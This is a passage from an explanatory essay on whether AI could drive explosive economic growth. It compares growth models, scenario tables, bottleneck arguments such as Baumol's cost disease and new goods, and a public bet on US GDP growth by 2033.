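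The blog's author attributes the slow growth almost entirely to the low σ and hardly at all to the automation rate. The March results suggest otherwise, since moving from the historical pace to the computer industry's pace leaves σ at 0.3 and is enough to produce an explosion. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between output, research and automation in a single number. Like the loop gain in Jones's earlier model, it has to exceed one for growth to explode. It is approximately

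(0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

where 0.5% is people's own improvement and 3% is initial output growth, including population growth. The full calculation gives 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers.

The historical case is very close to the threshold. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but so slowly that little would change this century. Raising σ to 0.5 in the approximation, with the same automation rate, gives 1.3, which is enough for an eventual explosion. The model therefore supports a slow acceleration over the next few decades much more firmly than it supports a permanent limit on growth.

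Jones similarly writes in his slides that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" He compares AI with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. But he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In his essay on AI and the economic future, Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because damaging a single essential link can do great harm.

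### Where 15% growth by 2030 comes from

Jones also co-wrote a much faster scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030. Anton Korinek is an economist at the AI company Anthropic. The paper presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. All three start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect 14% of the work people did in 2024 and handles a tenth of that 14%.

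| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The first four rows are assumptions or follow directly from them, and the last two are results. Even the extreme scenario reaches only half the growth rate that counts as explosive, and only for one country.

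Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 rather than 0.3, but this explains very little of the difference from the slower simulations. In their equations, if displaced workers found new jobs at once, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 43% above its path without AI at σ = 0.5 and about 42% above it at σ = 0.3. The published figure is 32% because the scenario also includes 12% unemployment and slow movement between occupations. By 2030 in this scenario, AI has roughly doubled productivity in less than a third of people's work, so the remaining tasks are not yet a severe constraint. A low σ would matter more if AI's productivity on its tasks kept rising.

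Most of the difference comes from the assumed pace of automation. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of tasks rises about twentyfold in three and a half years, and machines do 90% of that work outright. People lose an average of almost 9% of their remaining tasks each year, and about 14% in the final year. Jones and Tonetti estimated historical rates of 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry.

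Research accounts for almost none of the growth. The stock of ideas ends up only 0.6% above its path without AI, and new ideas don't speed up automation in this model, so any acceleration from AI improving itself must come from the assumptions about what AI can do. Korinek and colleagues therefore think their estimate of the innovation effect is probably a lower bound. The supply of capital matters much more. The GDP gain in the extreme scenario ranges from 21% to 43%, depending on how readily investment responds to higher returns.

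The model also leaves out robots, so AI can take over only cognitive work, which makes up 62% of what people do. Even with perfect AI, plentiful capital and workers who move freely, output could rise to only about seven times what it would be without AI. That is still enough for eight years of growth at 30% a year. The extreme scenario shows that bottlenecks need not prevent a short period of very fast growth if automation speeds up far beyond anything in the historical record.

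Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use. From the respondents' answers, the model produces a median forecast that GDP will be 8.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current growth figures can't rule any of them out. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing, and how much productivity rises in the sectors AI reaches.

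## What do those who expect explosive growth reply, and how well do the replies hold?

The most direct reply is that AI could eventually do every task, leaving no human bottleneck. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, supports this with a theory of why growth sped up in the past. On one set of estimates, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson thinks a feedback loop probably explains much of this: new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas then raised incomes instead of population, and growth stopped accelerating.

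If robots could do any job more cheaply than a person, the economy could once again turn output into workers, which would restore the loop. Most standard growth models then produce explosive growth, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that capable enough AI would arrive in time, and at least a one in three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. The historical part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Early figures for world output are very uncertain, and Davidson accepts that growth may have jumped once, around the industrial revolution, rather than building up over millennia.

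Later work describes how a fully automated economy would grow. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. Growth comes to depend on the expansion of computing power, and people may keep some jobs, but only ones that aren't needed for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy its own machines and factories. If the economy concentrated on the industries most important for this copying, it could double in about a year without any better technology. That is the fastest rate possible under these conditions, and it assumes that machines already do everything.

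Davidson gives two reasons to think that machines might automate every task. People have a finite set of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, so machines could in principle match them all. Firms could also reorganise work to avoid tasks that machines couldn't do. But he concedes that customers may want a person to do some work, such as care.

### When machines do everything but growth stays slow

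Benjamin Jones, who built the AI model with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's study and thought growth of 30% very unlikely. His most original objection applies even to full automation. For growth to explode, machines must be able to do each task, and adding more machines must also produce more of what people want from that task. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling their number would not get anyone across town faster and might worsen traffic. Faster travel needs a new kind of vehicle, so the bottleneck moves from production to invention.

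Davidson replied that income could rise enormously without new inventions. Average income in the world was about $10,000 a year, and some people spend more than $1 million. If AI let everybody live like them, output would rise a hundredfold. Jones answered that many countries are poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would solve these problems. Another difficulty is that some of what rich people buy cannot be mass-produced. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets among the goods that could hold back growth permanently.

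New products could also slow growth in measured GDP. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell (2025) illustrates the effect with a two-good economy in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. At first people make only the old good, and output grows by 2% a year. Then a breakthrough automates all production and makes a new good possible. For fourteen years productivity in both goods grows at 30% a year, compounded continuously. People already have as much of the old good as they want at its price, so they put all the extra capacity into the new one. By the end they consume one unit of the old good and 66 of the new.

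After that, the new good stops improving, while output of the old good doubles every year. Each doubling halves the value people place on another unit, so the old good's share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by 100% divided by 67, or 1.5% a year. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would double every year, although everyone would be worse off.

Baumol was concerned with existing goods that improve slowly. Trammell argues that inventors can keep adding new goods that improve slowly, even after machines do all the work. Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's post, replied that the mechanism is still Baumol's, because the slowdown comes from people's tastes and would occur even if the second good had always been available. Whether or not the mechanism is Baumol's, the example is a weak objection to a temporary explosion. Both goods cost the same during the first fourteen years,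 so measured GDP grows at 30% throughout that period and ends up 67 times as large before growth collapses.

In 2025 Trammell did not consider new goods a very strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation. By August 2026 they were the bottleneck that stood out most to him, because new ones can keep appearing forever. He gives about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply will permanently hold GDP growth to no more than ten times its present rate. If that doesn't happen, he thinks growth could peak anywhere from below today's rate to many orders of magnitude above it. His median is a peak of about ten times today's rate, roughly the threshold for explosive growth. He also thinks that if new goods kept GDP growth low while robots multiplied, it would be absurd to say that bottlenecks had prevented radical change.

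### A one-time gain that comes quickly

Growth could also explode for a while before automation is complete. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count growth as explosive if world output in any year is at least 30% above its previous peak. A one-time rise in the level of output can meet that test if it is large and fast enough. Their example is the hundredfold rise from automating nine tenths of tasks when σ is 0.5.

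The table applies the same formula, the ceiling from Aghion and colleagues' model, to other cases. It also shows how long each rise would take at 30% growth.

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.7-fold (4 years) | 4-fold (5 years) | 5.8-fold (7 years) |
| Nine tenths | 27-fold (13 years) | 100-fold (18 years) | about 350-fold (22 years) |

If it took a decade to automate half of all tasks and reach the ceiling, growth would average about 10% a year at the lowest of these elasticities and 19% at the highest, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. If nine tenths of tasks were automated over the same period, growth would average about 39% a year even at the lowest elasticity.

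Erdil and Besiroglu thought that only an elasticity below about a third would block very large gains, and that a value that low was probably outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, just under that threshold. The table suggests that this disagreement matters less than how much work AI can take over and how soon, since automating nine tenths of tasks still multiplies output by 27 at an elasticity of 0.3.

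In 2021, Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed about a similar calculation, of what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds and found that output would quadruple. (Jones did not state his elasticity, but his answer corresponds to about 0.37.) Both answers leave out the people and machines that automation would free for other tasks. If they were included, output would triple on Jones's figures and rise eightfold on Davidson's. Jones accepted that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than growth that stayed at 30%.

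This reply is weakest on speed. The formula gives the automated tasks unlimited machine labour, but building the machines takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. They also had no good evidence on what share of tasks would resist cheap automation, and they admitted that the gain might come too slowly for growth to become explosive. They therefore rated this argument below their other two, which rely on a fast-growing AI workforce, but still put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

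### Simulations that include bottlenecks

The research institute Epoch AI built a model called GATE to estimate how fast the economy could grow. In the model, companies invest in chips and better algorithms, AI becomes able to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.61, so the slow ones hold back output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can still exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70% of them.

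By the ceiling formula, automating 30% of tasks at this elasticity can raise output to at most about two and a half times its starting level. Growth of 20% a year would reach that ceiling in five years, so it can last only if further automation keeps raising the ceiling, as it does in the simulations.

Potlogea and Ho call the default results "far too aggressive to be plausible". The model has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They tried adding three obstacles:

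- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose tasks to AI cannot move to other tasks.

With all three in place, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. This is evidence that the result holds even with several obstacles at once. But the model leaves out the slow spread of technology between firms, the robots needed for manual work, and the market power of AI companies. It also leaves out some things that would speed growth up, including general improvements in technology.

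A more serious problem is the amount of investment. In GATE, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their jobs sooner would justify enormous spending. Even after Potlogea and Ho added the first two obstacles, it was still about 15% of world output. They take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they acknowledge that investors may see something the model lacks. Either way, GATE's rapid automation depends on investment that isn't being made, which undermines its dates more than its claim that growth would be very fast if automation went far enough.

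### Research aimed at the weak links

Bottlenecks may also be easier to remove than the slow simulations assume. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people would have strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. Baumol's cost disease strengthens those incentives. After forty years in the two-sector economy of factories and schools, teaching takes 94% of spending, so making teachers 1% more productive raises output by nearly 1%, while the same improvement in factories adds almost nothing.

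Davidson had made the related argument that once AI could do most mental work, an enormous amount of that work could go into automating the remaining tasks. But there has long been an incentive to automate such tasks, and Benjamin Jones notes that services have remained harder to improve than farming or manufacturing. For Davidson's argument to hold, AI would have to make research into automation much more productive as well as better directed.

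Coey's other main criticism is that Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent AI that improves itself. It treats an idea for a better AI the same as an idea for a better tractor. It also takes its values from decades in which AI did little research, and Coey doubts that they will hold if AI helps scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments. He suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI. These criticisms are reasonable, but Coey has not built a model with these extensions, and he admits that suggesting them is much easier than building them.

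World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that growth in such a model becomes explosive only if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, counting the returns from using AI in research as well as production. This is the same kind of test as the loop gain in Charles Jones's model, and whether the economy would pass it depends on how much the research achieves.

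Research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones argues that reasoning alone cannot choose between scientific theories, because an infinite number of them fit any set of facts. Scientists also need new facts from experiments, which take time. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait many years for the result. Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), lists slow experiments and the supply of raw materials among the strongest objections to explosive growth. He still thought it less likely than not that some bottleneck would keep growth in a highly automated economy below 30% a year.

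A bottleneck that economists have overlooked can also be a reason to expect faster growth. A speaker in a discussion published by Epoch AI gives the example of communication between researchers. Large projects are hard to divide among people because each person has only a vague idea of what the others are doing. If this has been slowing research, AI systems that share information more easily could speed research up in a way that existing economic models don't include.

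Evidence from AI companies is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This is consistent with a bottleneck in research, where the remaining human work sets the pace. In November the evaluator METR analysed OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The acceleration is striking, but several steps lie between better text prediction and higher economic output. Software research is also unusually well suited to rapid progress, because researchers can run many of their experiments on computers. Faster progress there is therefore weak evidence of how quickly building work or childcare could improve.

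### Double-digit growth by the 2030s

Leading figures in AI expect growth to speed up soon. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several of their forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15% a year, which is well short of explosive growth. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that growth could reach 30% or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles during the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas read Douglas as predicting a doubling every year, or growth of 100%.

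Moll and Imas are economists who expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, and they accept that standard theory allows output to do the same. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
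- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to goods that need human contact, scarce materials or work that machines can't fully do.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first assumption excludes a long diffusion lag and the second excludes Baumol's cost disease. The fifth seems stronger than a short burst requires. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches double-digit growth with almost no help from new ideas, so growth could still reach double digits if only the fifth assumption failed.

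They also recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in fifteen years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, though it sounds dramatic, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. This is a good check on careless forecasts, but intuition about what is possible comes from past growth. Davidson imagines an economist in 1600 dismissing 3% growth because the economy would have to double every 25 years. The economist would have been wrong, although growth that fast was still three centuries away.

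Moll has also bet money on his view. He and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession does not count, and AI systems do not count as people. At these odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks such growth has more than a 20% chance, so MacAskill's side need not think it likely by 2033.
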